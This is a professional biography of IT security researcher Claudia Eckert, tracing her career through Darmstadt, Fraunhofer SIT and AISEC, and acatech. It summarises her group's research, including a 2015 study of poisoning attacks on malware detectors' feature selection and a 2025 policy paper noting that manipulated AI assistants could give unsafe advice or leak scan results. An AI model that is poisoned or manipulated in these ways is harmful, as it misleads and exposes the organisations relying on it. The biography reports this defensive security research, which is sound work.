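# Claudia Eckert: a professional biography, from computer science to Fraunhofer AISEC and acatech

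## Education, first professorships and the Darmstadt years

Claudia Eckert (born 1959) is a German computer scientist who specializes in IT security. Since 1 July 2025 she has been President of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public on technology. She leads the academy on the scientific side, and Siegfried Russwurm has been her counterpart on the business side since April 2026 (acatech, 2026). Until 30 September 2026 she also directed the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) in Garching, near Munich. She founded the institute while holding a chair at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

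### German research careers and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft

In the 1980s and 1990s, the route to a professorship had one more stage in Germany than in Britain or the United States. Students first took a Diplom, a long first degree at about the level of a present-day master's. They then took a doctorate, which most computer science candidates wrote while working as paid researchers in a professor's group. The extra stage, after the doctorate, was the habilitation, which universities long expected of anyone who wanted to become a professor. It usually required a second thesis, and the faculty examined both the thesis and the candidate's ability to teach. Candidates who passed gained the right to teach a subject independently, but the qualification did not come with a job.

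To become a professor, the candidate needed a call (*Ruf*), a university's formal offer of a particular professorship. Someone with several calls can use the competing offers to negotiate for staff, equipment and salary. A chair is a full professorship, normally with a research group, and W3 is the top salary grade for professors.

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a non-profit organisation founded in 1949, does a large share of the applied research that takes place outside Germany's universities. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, the organisation has nearly 32,000 employees, 75 institutes and an annual budget of €3.6 billion. Contract research, meaning projects that a client or funder pays for, brings in €3.1 billion of that budget. Companies contributed €867 million in 2024, a little under a quarter of the budget. The institutes also compete for public project funds, and the federal and state governments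 pay a base grant that supports early research with no customer yet. The organisation was much smaller when Eckert worked in Darmstadt. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Jahresbericht 2010 Gesundheitsforschung* lists 60 institutes, more than 18,000 staff and a yearly research volume of €1.66 billion.

Fraunhofer institutes and universities often recruit together. In a joint appointment, one person holds a university chair and directs a research institute. The same procedure can also fill posts below the director's. For instance, the University of Bonn and the nearby institute Fraunhofer FKIE ran a joint search for a new professorship in IT security and chose Michael Meier, according to a release on the science press service idw. Two further recruits, Delphine Reinhardt and Matthew Smith, had their main posts at the university and secondary ones at FKIE. The arrangement gives an institute access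 to students and basic research, and it gives a professor laboratories and staff that a university department might struggle to afford. It can also help keep researchers. Bonn and FKIE credited their alliance with persuading Smith to turn down Darmstadt and Stuttgart.

### Bonn, Oldenburg and the Munich doctorate

Eckert took her first degree, a Diplom in computer science, at the University of Bonn, with a minor in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. She then worked as a researcher at the University of Oldenburg and later at TUM, where she completed her doctorate in 1993 and would spend much of her later career. The fullest account of these years is TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Claudia Eckert übernimmt Horst-Görtz-Stiftungsprofessur an der TUD* (2001), the press release on her appointment to her second professorship.

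It is less clear who supervised the doctorate. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Claudia Eckert 0001* lists the thesis without a supervisor. Peter Paul Spies is the most likely supervisor. According to TUMcampus' retirement notice *Peter Paul Spies* (2008), he became a professor in Bonn in 1972, moved to Oldenburg and arrived at TUM in 1991. Eckert passed through the same three universities in the same order. His subject throughout was the management of distributed systems, which was also hers. This evidence is circumstantial, and it would fit just as well if she had moved with his group but had a different formal supervisor.

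The 321-page thesis is titled *Konzepte und Verfahren zur Konstruktion sicherer, verteilter Systeme* ("Concepts and methods for the construction of secure, distributed systems"). A distributed system is a set of computers that work together over a network, ideally so smoothly that users can treat them as one machine. A secure one must prevent unauthorised people and programs from reading or changing its data, and must stay usable when somebody tries to disrupt it.

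On a single computer, the operating system can enforce such rules by checking every program's request for a file before granting it. When the work is spread over many machines, there is no longer a single checkpoint. Suppose a user logs in at one computer and starts a program on a second, which then requests a confidential file from a third. The third computer has had no direct contact with the user. It has to verify that the request came from the second machine and that nobody altered it on the way, rely on the second machine to have identified the user correctly, and judge whether the user meant to give the program this much authority. Even if it decides correctly, a program with every right to read the file can copy its contents to another machine, where the original restrictions no longer apply.

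The word "construction" in Eckert's title suggests that she wanted to build protection into a system's structure, a more ambitious aim than patching these gaps one at a time in a finished system. She kept to this theme, publishing "Developing secure applications: a systematic approach" with D. Marek in 1997. In 2001, TU Darmstadt still described the systematic construction of secure IT systems, or security engineering, as a focus of her research.

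### Habilitation and Bremen

Eckert's habilitation thesis, *Sichere, verteilte Systeme: Konzepte, Modelle und Systemarchitekturen* ("Secure, distributed systems: concepts, models and system architectures"), also came from TUM, whose publication record dates it to November 1998. TU Darmstadt dates the habilitation to 1999. Both dates may well be right, since a faculty needs time to examine a thesis before awarding the qualification.

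The titles of the two theses are similar, and her other publications from the decade show what she worked on between them. dblp lists eight of her publications from the 1990s, including the doctoral thesis. The earliest, from 1990, is a workshop paper on memory management in a project called Veritos. Several later ones, written with Markus Pizka, cover programming languages and tools for distributed computing and are more about efficiency than protection. The rest deal with security, including a short 1996 paper on security models, which are formal statements of who may do what with which data. She therefore came to security while also working on how operating systems and distributed programs function.

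In 2000, Bremen, Braunschweig and Gießen all offered her professorships, and she chose the University of Bremen. Further offers came from Zurich in April 2001 and Darmstadt in June, and she started in Darmstadt that winter term. Her exact first day in Bremen is uncertain, but the professorship lasted less than two years and may have lasted barely one. This is probably why some accounts of her career omit it. The short CV on TU München's page *Prof. Dr. Claudia Eckert*, for example, begins with Darmstadt in 2001.

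### The chair in Darmstadt

The Darmstadt post was a chair funded by a private donor, Horst Görtz, an entrepreneur from the security company Utimaco Safeware, who had promised it in February 2000. The idea came from Heinz Thielmann, who headed the Fraunhofer institute in the city and was an honorary professor at the university. Thielmann also sat on Utimaco's supervisory board, which oversees the company's management. The university, the institute and the donor's firm were therefore in close contact before there was any candidate. Eckert, the person they chose, was to work for both the university and the institute.

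Eckert took the chair and joined the institute's leadership at the same time. Her research programme had a practical side that suited an applied institute. According to TU Darmstadt, it covered secure business processes that run across several computers and secure remote collaboration, besides security engineering.

The chair made her the head of a research group, whereas before she had been an author with a few collaborators. dblp lists eight entries for her in the whole of the 1990s and fourteen in 2007 alone. Almost all of the 2007 entries have co-authors, and some names, including Thomas Stibor, Frederic Stumpf and Christoph Krauß, recur from year to year. Her topics also widened to include mobile devices and sensor networks. Her German textbook *IT-Sicherheit* grew from 737 pages in the second edition (2003) to 925 in the fifth (2008).

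Darmstadt became a larger centre for IT security in these years. In 2008 the university, the Fraunhofer institute and Hochschule Darmstadt, the city's university of applied sciences, set up the Center for Advanced Security Research Darmstadt (CASED) with money from LOEWE, a research funding programme of the state of Hesse. TU Darmstadt (2010) quoted a guest lecturer who called CASED the largest research centre for IT security in Europe, though this was a visitor's compliment, not a comparison of staff or budgets. Such a joint centre would have been hard to set up without an institute that already worked closely with the university, but how much of the initiative was Eckert's is unclear.

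### Fraunhofer SIT

The institute she joined had recently come to Fraunhofer from GMD, a publicly funded German research centre for information technology based in Sankt Augustin near Bonn. In October 2000, two moderators, Arnold Picot and a Professor Sommerlatte, presented a plan to merge GMD with the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft at a press conference advertised in idw's *Wissenschafts-Pressekonferenz "Fusion GMD – Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft"*. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin institute that also came from GMD, dates the merger to 2001, the year Eckert arrived in Darmstadt.

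The Darmstadt site was about 25 years old by then. GMD (1999) had marked the anniversary with a book, *25 years GMD Darmstadt*, which suggests the site began around 1974. Fraunhofer's publication database lists the book under the present institute, with keywords such as digital signature, smartcard and protocol, so security was evidently an established subject in Darmstadt before Fraunhofer or Eckert arrived.

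In 2001 the abbreviation SIT stood for *Sichere Telekooperation* (secure telecooperation), meaning joint work over networks. By the time Fraunhofer SIT published *Fraunhofer-Institut für Sichere Informationstechnologie. Jahresbericht 2006/2007* (2007), it had its present name, the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology. The initials stayed the same, but the remit became broader, since information technology covers much more than remote collaboration.

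Fraunhofer SIT today tests the security of other organisations' systems, helps build protection into new ones, analyses threats and risks, and helps set national and international standards. The institute's *Profile* lists a staff of 276, including research assistants, as of November 2025. That figure dates from fifteen years after Eckert's time there, so it is not a measure of the institute's size under her.

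The clearest change at SIT under Eckert was its expansion to Garching. In January 2009 the institute, which already had sites in Darmstadt and in Birlinghoven near Bonn, opened two project groups there, from which AISEC later developed. In Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Sichere und zuverlässige Hard- und Software* (2009), Eckert said the expansion would help SIT reach the Munich region and Bavarian companies, and would add to what the two older sites could do.

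According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Eckert took up a W3 professorship at TUM in January 2009 to tie the new groups to the university. TUM dates the professorship from 2008, the same year it gives for the end of her Darmstadt chair. An appointment late in 2008 with a start at the new year would account for both dates. She now held a chair in Munich while directing an institute headquartered in Darmstadt, some 300 kilometres away. This was unusual, because a joint appointment normally pairs an institute with a nearby university.

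### When she led SIT

TUM gives her leadership of SIT as 2001 to 2011. Both ends of that range need some care.

Eckert was in the leadership of SIT from 2001, but probably not as its head at first. In the November 2001 release reporting that she had joined the leadership, TU Darmstadt called Thielmann the head of SIT. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft was calling Eckert head of the institute by May 2009, so she took over at some point in between.

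The final date conflicts with records about her successor, Michael Waidner, who came from IBM. Fraunhofer SIT's *Prof. Dr. Michael Waidner* lists him as director of the institute and professor at TU Darmstadt since the end of 2010. An email from the time suggests that the change came slightly earlier. Ulrich Flegel, a researcher at the software company SAP, told fellow members of the German Informatics Society's security section that Waidner had agreed to give the speech in honour of the prizewinner at a ceremony on 18 November 2010, "in his new role" as head of Fraunhofer SIT. Eckert had suggested asking him. A notice of 28 February 2011 about a new research centre, *TU Darmstadt wins BMBF Competence Center for IT Security “EC SPRIDE”* (2011), also refers to Waidner as head of SIT.

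Eckert most likely handed over the institute in the autumn of 2010. Three separate sources contradict TUM's date of 2011, including a message written at the time by someone with no reason to simplify her career history. A plausible explanation for TUM's date is that she still led part of SIT until 1 July 2011, when her project group in Garching became a separate research institution within the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft.

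## Founding and directing Fraunhofer AISEC

The two project groups in Garching became a full institute within five years. Eckert built it up while holding her new chair at TUM, the Chair for IT Security (*Lehrstuhl für Sicherheit in der Informatik*), then part of the computer science faculty.

TU München lists Eckert's professorship and her leadership of AISEC on one line of her CV, both "since 2008", but Fraunhofer AISEC dates its own founding to 2009. The 2008 date most likely applies only to the professorship. She must have been planning the groups that year for them to open in January 2009, but there was no institute to lead yet.

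### From project group to institute

The groups started at a business park in Garching-Hochbrück, with support from the Bavarian government. Their task was to protect both software and hardware. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft pointed out in 2009 that most IT components were now inside products other than PCs and laptops. A thief or a competitor often has time to take such a product apart.

A Fraunhofer project group has its own staff and subject, but it belongs to an existing institute, which is responsible for its budget. State governments often help with the start-up costs. If the group attracts too few clients, Fraunhofer can close it or merge it back into the parent institute. Her group's dependence on its parent institute, SIT, probably became awkward for Eckert between the autumn of 2010, when she handed SIT over to Michael Waidner, and the following summer.

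On 1 July 2011 AISEC became a separate research institution (*Einrichtung*), Fraunhofer's intermediate form between a project group and an institute. It had its own leadership and budget, and had to show that it could cover its costs. The April slides *Applied and Integrated Security* (Eckert, 2012) list its funding as up to 30% direct state funding and 70% research projects for third parties. This is the usual Fraunhofer mix, and it meant that AISEC had to win most of its budget again every few years.

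AISEC became an independent institute within the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft in December 2013. The change probably mattered more for its standing and permanence than for its daily finances, which already followed the Fraunhofer model. Bavaria had also committed itself to supporting AISEC by then. According to *IT Security is Becoming Cornerstone of German Economy*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the state planned in 2013 to develop AISEC into a security centre of national and European importance. The plan was part of "Digital Bavaria", a five-year, €250 million programme, though most of the money was for other areas, such as mobile communication and energy networks.

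### Sites, staff and budget

AISEC opened a site in Berlin in 2014 and another in Weiden, a town in eastern Bavaria, in 2017. The Berlin department designs secure systems that ordinary people can use, such as digital identity cards. The Weiden department works on applied cryptography and network protocols. In autumn 2019 the headquarters moved to the Garching research campus, where TUM's computer scientists also work. The new building has specially secured areas for sensitive projects.

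Eckert's slides list 54 full-time posts and more than 20 student researchers for 2011, more than 65 posts for 2012, and a forecast of more than 80 for 2014. The institution seems to have grown faster than forecast, since CORDIS listed around 80 scientific and technical staff in about 2013.

Figures for the 2020s come from two Fraunhofer AISEC annual reports, the *Jahresbericht 2023* for 2021 and the *Jahresbericht 2024* for the later years. Research volume here is roughly the annual budget, including the base grant and project income.

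| Year | Research volume (€ million) | Employees | Student assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.12 | 130 | 88 |
| 2022 | 15.66 | 141 | 90 |
| 2023 | 20.63 | 154 | 85 |
| 2024 | 20.77 | 166 | 66 |

The budget grew by 47% in three years. Almost all of the increase came before 2024, most of it in 2023. The number of employees rose more steadily, by 28% over the same period, while the number of student assistants fell by a quarter.

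In late 2026 Fraunhofer AISEC reported a staff of around 260. That figure almost certainly includes student assistants, because otherwise the number of employees would have risen by more than half in two years. The 2024 total, including student assistants, was 232.

### Two directors and two chairs

Eckert ran AISEC with Georg Sigl, who holds TUM's Chair of Security in Information Technology and has been a director since 2010, when AISEC was still a project group. As managing director, Eckert had overall responsibility. They seem to have divided the rest of the work by field. Sigl's field is hardware, including chips and the physical attacks that can extract secrets stored in them. He also speaks for a group on trustworthy electronics that VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, helped to set up in 2024. Eckert worked mainly on operating systems, applications and networks,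 and the 2024 annual report names her as the contact for companies with questions about new EU security rules. Their fields overlapped, since she also researched embedded systems, the small computers inside other products.

Managers below Eckert handled much of the daily work of running the institute. In 2012 AISEC had three research groups, and F. Stumpf, presumably her Darmstadt co-author Frederic Stumpf, led the one for embedded security. By 2024 it had seven departments, covering areas from chips to cloud services.

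Having a university chair alongside the institute helped most with recruitment. Young researchers could work on client projects at AISEC while doing a doctorate at TUM, and the institute advertises this as a reason to join. Nisha Jacob Kabakci, for example, researched embedded security at AISEC while doing a doctorate with Sigl, which she finished in 2020. She then led the institute's group for physical attacks on chips and defences against them.

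Eckert's chair at the Technical University of Munich also supplied staff to AISEC. The university's list of the chair's former members includes Jörn Eichler, who became head of AISEC's department for secure software engineering, and Krista Grothoff, who also moved to AISEC. Others went to BMW, Bosch and SAP, so the chair trained people for the kind of company AISEC wanted as clients.

The university and the institute also shared projects. One of them, PoQsiKom, described in the 2024 report, was meant to let a trained person restart a machine tool safely from another location. A light barrier stops such a machine when somebody steps too close, and restarting it had previously required someone on site. TUM did the work closest to basic research, building the hardware platform for the security chip and working with Siemens on the encryption. AISEC secured the operating system and helped turn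 the research into something a manufacturer could use. The machine-tool maker TRUMPF tested the result in a demonstrator.

### Work for clients

AISEC sells studies, security tests, prototypes and training. Its early work included a remote car key, which Eckert presented in 2012. In a common design, the car and the key hold the same secret code, so anyone who extracts the code from the car can copy the key. AISEC instead used two mathematically linked codes, a private one stored in the key and a public one stored in the car. The car can recognise the key using the public code, but that code can't be used to make a copy of the key, so the manufacturer no longer has to protect a secret in every car.

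In a later project, PoQuID, AISEC worked with the chipmaker Infineon and the Bundesdruckerei, the company that prints Germany's passports, to protect passports against quantum computers. The chip in a German passport uses encryption that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, which would let someone forge the chip's proof that the document is genuine. In 2023 the partners presented a version of the standard passport protocol that should resist such attacks. Passport chips have very little computing power, so speed was the main difficulty, but the check takes only two seconds.

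It will take much longer to reach travellers. Marian Margraf, who co-leads AISEC's centre for post-quantum cryptography, expected international standardisation to take at least five years. On that timetable, an old-style passport issued in 2028 could still be in use in 2038, because passports can be valid for ten years. Margraf cited forecasts that the first powerful quantum computers would arrive in the mid-2030s.

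The project's partners were also represented on AISEC's board of trustees. The head of the Bundesdruckerei chaired it at the time, and an Infineon executive was a member. Such ties help an applied institute find problems that industry will pay to solve, but they also give a few large companies considerable influence over what it works on.

The most ambitious hardware project of Eckert's last year was a security chip, the RISC-V Secure Element, which AISEC developed with two other Fraunhofer institutes. Such a chip gives a device a protected place to store its keys. RISC-V is an open standard for processor design, so outsiders can inspect more of the chip than they usually could. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases* (2026), the institutes presented the chip in July and offered it for licensing on 28 September, after the prototype had passed its functional tests. Those tests show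 that the chip works as designed, but not whether it can withstand a determined attacker. AISEC is well equipped to investigate that, having become a security testing partner in June for OpenTitan, a rival open-source design.

AISEC also offers QuBA, a risk assessment method for simple devices. An employee answers 30 to 40 questions in a spreadsheet, which takes an hour or two, and receives a list of necessary and possible security measures. One user is SICK, a German sensor manufacturer with more than a thousand products that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets minimum security requirements for digital products. In the 2024 report, SICK's Ingo Münch said that over a thousand assessments were still to come and that the company was trying to speed them up.

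### The Cognitive Internet Technologies cluster

On 1 January 2018 Eckert became spokesperson of the Fraunhofer Cluster of Excellence Cognitive Internet Technologies (CCIT), which pools the expertise of more than 20 institutes. Such clusters are joint research programmes whose member institutes keep their own directors and budgets, so she represented and coordinated the work of colleagues who did not report to her. AISEC was the cluster's lead institute and provided its head office's contact address.

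The cluster covers the whole path that data takes from a sensor to a distant data centre. One of its projects, AIQ-Bo, put a sensor and a small AI model into a bolt for wind turbines and bridge cranes. The model evaluates vibrations locally and sends a message only when something looks wrong, which saves energy and network traffic. The heavier work of training and updating the model happens in the cloud.

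Security matters at every step of such a chain, because a false reading at the start can lead to a wrong decision at the end. This may be why Fraunhofer gave the lead to a security institute. In a later project on factory machines with five institutes, AISEC's part was to check the connected systems automatically for weaknesses. It is unclear whether Eckert remained spokesperson after she left AISEC.

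### The 2026 handover

The search for a successor took almost three years. Fraunhofer AISEC's December advertisement, *Full Professor in »Software & System Security«* (2023), offered a TUM professorship together with the post of institute director, "to begin as soon as possible". It specified a joint appointment under the Karlsruhe model, in which the university employs the professor, who runs the institute as a secondary post. Applicants needed an excellent research record and had to have led large groups and raised money from both science and industry. Few people in IT security meet all these requirements, and many who do could earn far more in a company.

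Applications for the post closed in February 2024, but it was open again in August 2025. The Technical University of Munich's *Full Professor in »Software & System Security«* (2025) repeats the earlier text almost word for word, including its seven research areas. The first round had evidently not produced a director. By then Eckert was President of acatech, and she ran both the institute and the academy for fifteen months.

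She left as managing director on 30 September 2026, according to Fraunhofer's *Press/Newsroom* (2026) and her profile at the science organisation Falling Walls, *Claudia Eckert*. Sigl, who had helped to direct AISEC for sixteen years, took over that post. On 1 October Franziska Boenisch joined him as a director and took up a chair at TUM. She came from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In an idw release about an earlier fellowship, she described her agenda as trustworthy and socially responsible AI.

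It is harder to establish whether Boenisch also inherited Eckert's chair, because AISEC uses two names for Boenisch's chair. In its press release of 22 October, AISEC calls it the Chair of Software and Systems Security, but in its general description of the institute it uses the name of Eckert's chair, the Chair for IT Security. The first is probably the official title, since it matches both advertisements. The second may remain from an old description in which AISEC changed only the professor's name. AISEC is also loose with such titles in English, and in the same press release it calls Sigl's chair "Information Security".

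Boenisch is most likely Eckert's successor in the chair, under a new title, although neither advertisement mentions Eckert. Like Eckert, she combines a TUM chair in IT security with a directorship at AISEC, though without the managing role. German universities often redefine a chair when its holder leaves, so the new title does not rule out a succession. The change of department does not rule it out either. Eckert's chair belonged to the old computer science faculty, which TUM has since merged into a larger school, and Boenisch's is in that school's Department of Computer Engineering.

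## Research on system security and machine learning, and her position on trustworthy AI

Eckert published most of her work while running an institute. A TU München page, whose publication list ends in 2021, credits her with more than 160 reviewed papers. dblp lists 116 conference papers and 24 journal articles, and as of March 2025 it showed no new research papers after 2021.

Nearly all the papers have co-authors, mostly members of her research groups. Her name usually comes last or close to last, where computer scientists often put the head of the group. It is rarely clear from the papers who did what. Most likely she chose the research directions, raised the money and supervised, while the first authors did most of the experiments.

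### The textbook

Her textbook *IT-Sicherheit* is the main exception, since she is its only author. It passed 1,000 pages with the seventh edition (2012), and the eleventh (2023) has 1,040. The book starts with basic terms and the goals of protection, then covers particular threats such as viruses, worms and networks of hijacked computers. Eckert updates it as technology changes. For the tenth edition (2018), she added blockchains and the protocols behind WhatsApp and Signal.

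The publisher advertises the tenth edition of Eckert's *IT-Sicherheit* (2018) as the standard work on the subject. There is some evidence that students use the book. The publisher put the tenth edition in its student series and the eleventh in a textbook package for libraries, and university libraries in Karlsruhe and Berlin hold copies. Eleven editions also suggest steady demand, but none of this shows how many courses assign the book.

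### From access control to malware detection

Her early papers continue the subject of her doctoral thesis, protecting data that many computers share. In 2000 she and two co-authors presented GSFS, an encrypted file system for groups of users. In Darmstadt she worked with Patrick Röder and Omid Tafreschi on history-based access control, in which the right to read a document depends partly on what people have done with it. For example, a passage copied from a confidential report can stay confidential in the document it is copied into.

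Another approach, attribute-based encryption, builds the access rule into the encryption. The owner of a medical file can encrypt it for any cardiologist at a certain hospital without knowing their names. In 2008, Sascha Müller, Stefan Katzenbeisser and Eckert published a distributed version, in which several authorities can issue the attributes. The hospital could confirm where somebody works, and a medical board could confirm the specialty.

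Such rules are of little use on a computer that an attacker already controls, so from about 2007 Eckert and Frederic Stumpf worked on trusted hardware, especially the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs. The chip records which software the computer has loaded and signs the record, so that another computer can check it before sending any data. This check, called attestation, can reveal that somebody has replaced a program, but not that a trusted program has a flaw. With Dominik Merli and her co-director Georg Sigl, Eckert also studied chips that derive an identity from tiny, random manufacturing differences.

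Malware can switch off a security program running on the same computer or feed it false information. One remedy is to run the whole system as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and monitor it from outside. Jonas Pfoh, Christian Schneider and Eckert published a formal model of this technique, called virtual machine introspection, in 2009. The monitoring program is harder to attack, but it has access only to raw memory and processor activity, which it must match to files and programs. In 2011 the same three researchers presented Nitro, a tool that records a virtual machine's system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or make a network connection.

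Recordings like these soon become too long for people to read, so the three turned to machine learning. In 2013 they recognised malware by its system calls, using a method for comparing sequences. Eckert had already worked on learning systems between 2004 and 2006, when she and Thomas Stibor studied detectors modelled on the immune system and questioned whether one popular version suited the task at all. Members of her group later also examined how malware can evade detectors that rely on machine learning.

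### The 2015 paper on data poisoning

A detector that learns from examples can learn the wrong thing if an attacker supplies some of them. Eckert's group was working on such data poisoning by 2012, when Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Eckert published an attack that changes the labels on training examples. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) examined an earlier step, the choice of features, in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*

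A feature is a measurable property of an example. In this study the examples were PDF files, which can carry malicious code, and each feature counted how often a certain keyword occurred in a file. A detector trained with many features on few examples easily learns coincidences instead of real patterns. Designers therefore keep only the most informative features, which also makes the detector faster and its decisions easier to explain.

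The researchers tested three common methods: LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. Each gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. It then looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

average of ½(f(x) − y)² over the training files + λΩ(w)

Here y is the correct label, malicious or harmless, written as +1 or −1. The first part measures how far the scores are from the labels. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so removes those features. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which tends to keep more features, each with a smaller influence. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

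The attacker in the study could add files to the training data but could not alter existing files or choose labels freely. The researchers also capped each keyword count at 20, since an attacker who could repeat a keyword without limit would have had unlimited influence. Their algorithm adjusted the added files step by step to make the detector as inaccurate as possible, relearning the weights after each change. The attacker always knew the features and the learning method, but had the real training data in one version and only a similar collection in the other.

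The researchers collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDFs and took 114 keywords from the first thousand samples. They trained each detector on 300 files, tested it on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five random selections. Without an attack, LASSO misclassified about 2% of the test files. Adding 75 poisoned files, which then made up 20% of the training data, raised its error rate to about 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage than adding the carefully designed files.

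The choice of features broke down much sooner. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the features that each method ranked highest before and after the attack, using an index that corrects for chance:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

There are d features, each list contains k of them, and the two lists share r. Two random lists of 30 from 114 features would share about eight, which gives an index of zero, and identical lists give an index of one. The index for LASSO fell almost to zero with less than 5% poisoned data, or about 15 files added to the 300. Whether the attacker had the real training data made little difference.

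LASSO has a reputation for robustness and copes well with random errors, which tend to cancel out. Poisoned files, however, all skew the detector in the same direction, and a detector that relies on a few features is easier to skew. Ridge regression resisted the poisoning better, probably because it spreads the weight more evenly across features.

The experiment was small, whereas a company might train its detector on millions of files. Xiao and colleagues left open how the damage depends on the number of training files per feature. All three methods are also linear and much simpler than a modern neural network. The study is strong evidence that feature selection can be a weak point, but its percentages don't apply to other systems.

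The paper does not list individual contributions, but the authors' affiliations and the references give some clues. The first author, Huang Xiao, was in Munich, as was Eckert. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli were at the University of Cagliari, and the paper's scheme for classifying attacks builds on Biggio's earlier work. Gavin Brown of the University of Manchester had published on feature selection.

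### The 2016 paper on malware families

The second paper was a purely Munich project. In *Deep Learning for Classification of Malware System Call Sequences* (2016), Kolosnjaji, Zarras and colleagues used neural networks to sort malware into families of related programs. Every sample was already known to be malicious, so the study did not test whether a network can tell malware from harmless software. Sorting still helps analysts, who receive far more samples than they can take apart by hand and want to know which ones are new.

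The researchers ran each sample in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could do no harm, and recorded its system calls. Malware authors can make a program's code unreadable, but the program still needs system calls to get anything from the operating system. The team used the names that antivirus products had given the samples as the correct answers. Because these products often name the same sample differently, the team grouped samples with similar sets of names and kept the ten largest groups, 4,753 samples in all.

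The data contained only 60 different calls. The team shortened long repetitions of the same call and represented each remaining call as a row of 60 digits, all zeros except for a one marking which call it was. Two convolutional layers in the network detected informative combinations of neighbouring calls, three at a time. A recurrent layer, which retains information about earlier inputs, then processed the results in order, and the network output a probability for each family.

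| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 47.5 |
| Simple (feedforward) neural network | 79.8 |
| Support vector machine | 87.4 |
| Convolutional layers only | 89.2 |
| Convolutional and recurrent layers | 89.4 |

The combined network performed best, but by a smaller margin than the paper's emphasis on deep learning suggests. It beat the support vector machine, an older and simpler method, by two percentage points, which Kolosnjaji and colleagues report as statistically significant. The recurrent layer added only 0.2 points.

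The average does not show that the network recognised nine of the ten families almost perfectly but failed to identify a single sample of the tenth, Mikey. It usually misclassified these samples as Zusy, a family that behaves very similarly. The support vector machine also failed on Mikey, so the problem probably lay in the data. Either the recorded calls did not contain the difference between the two families, or the antivirus names had separated programs that belong to the same family.

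All four authors worked at TUM. The malware collection came from a system for gathering and analysing samples. George Webster had led work on that system, and Bojan Kolosnjaji was the first author of several related papers.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledged that a sandbox shows only what a program does on one run, and that malware could hide its behaviour among irrelevant calls. They also divided the samples at random, so the network trained on malware from the same period as the test malware, whereas in real use it would meet newer programs. *Learning Fast and Slow* (2017) lists this change over time as one reason why learned detectors still raised many false alarms, along with small data sets, poorly chosen features and the variety of software. Other researchers later outperformed the Munich design with a network that also uses the details of each call, such as which file a program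 tries to open.

### The 2025 paper on generative AI

Eckert set out her views on AI most fully in a June 2025 discussion paper on generative AI and cybersecurity by the scientific working group of Germany's National Cyber Security Council (Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat, 2025). A headline in Fraunhofer AISEC's newsletter, *Innovating with Security* (2025), describes the paper as written for the "German Scientific Council". This sounds like the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the German government on universities and research, but the newsletter's introduction and the paper itself both name a different body.

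The group formed in October 2018 and had seven members, including Michael Waidner, Eckert's successor at SIT. Eckert was the main author, but the paper appeared in the group's name, so it may contain compromises.

Its central claim is that generative AI can improve security only if the AI is trustworthy, meaning robust, protective of privacy, transparent, traceable and free of discrimination. Otherwise, the supposed opportunities become further risks. For example, an AI assistant asked how to configure a company's firewall may recommend an unsafe setting because somebody has manipulated it or because it has made something up. It may also leak the results of the company's security scans, which would give an attacker a list of weak points.

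The paper describes risks at three levels. Individual users may reveal company secrets in their questions or use faulty code without checking it. Criminals can use AI to produce malware, deepfakes and disinformation in large quantities. AI can also help even criminals with little expertise prepare more complex attacks by finding weaknesses and collecting information about a target.

Defenders can use many of the same AI abilities to spot attacks in progress, take over routine work such as reading log files, and find flaws in software before its release. The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat hopes that this could eventually make attacks unprofitable. That is possible, but AI also lowers attackers' costs, and the paper has no estimate of which effect is larger. The group also accepts that AI might respond to attacks with no human involved, provided that people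 can trace its decisions and that it works from carefully checked data.

The five recommendations to politicians are:

- research into specialised AI models that need less computing power, and into how language models work internally
- development of trustworthy AI tools for cybersecurity
- new tests and certificates for AI systems, including mathematical proofs for critical components
- secure environments in which companies and authorities can adapt and run existing models
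- a pilot project for AI in public administration, which others could copy

They rest on an economic argument. Large general models become outdated within months, so the paper advises Germany to concentrate on smaller ones trained on the specialised data of its industries and authorities. The paper says experts agree on this, but cites none. The argument is also incomplete, because a specialised model usually starts from a general one and becomes outdated with it. The paper implicitly accepts this in its fourth recommendation, which is about using the powerful models already on the market. Following its advice would probably reduce Germany's dependence on foreign suppliers, but not end it.

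One technique the paper favours is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model retrieves information from a separate database before it answers. The operator can check and update the database without retraining the model, and users can see where an answer comes from. According to the paper, the technique makes invented answers much rarer but does not eliminate them.

Eckert and her colleagues treat the EU's AI Act as a set of requirements to design for. They want robustness, fairness and privacy built into new systems from the start, much as her thesis sought to build security into distributed systems. They expect ready-made examples to give smaller companies more legal certainty, and propose trying out their ideas in the test environments that the Act requires member states to set up.

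The most surprising omission is the deliberate manipulation of AI systems, which Eckert's group had studied for years. The paper calls the possible damage very serious but sets the subject aside because researchers have long been working on it, although data poisoning and manipulated inputs still appear in its list of risks to users. It also gives no costs for its recommendations. Several of them would fund the kind of work AISEC does, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to seek an outside opinion.

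### AIgenCY and later statements

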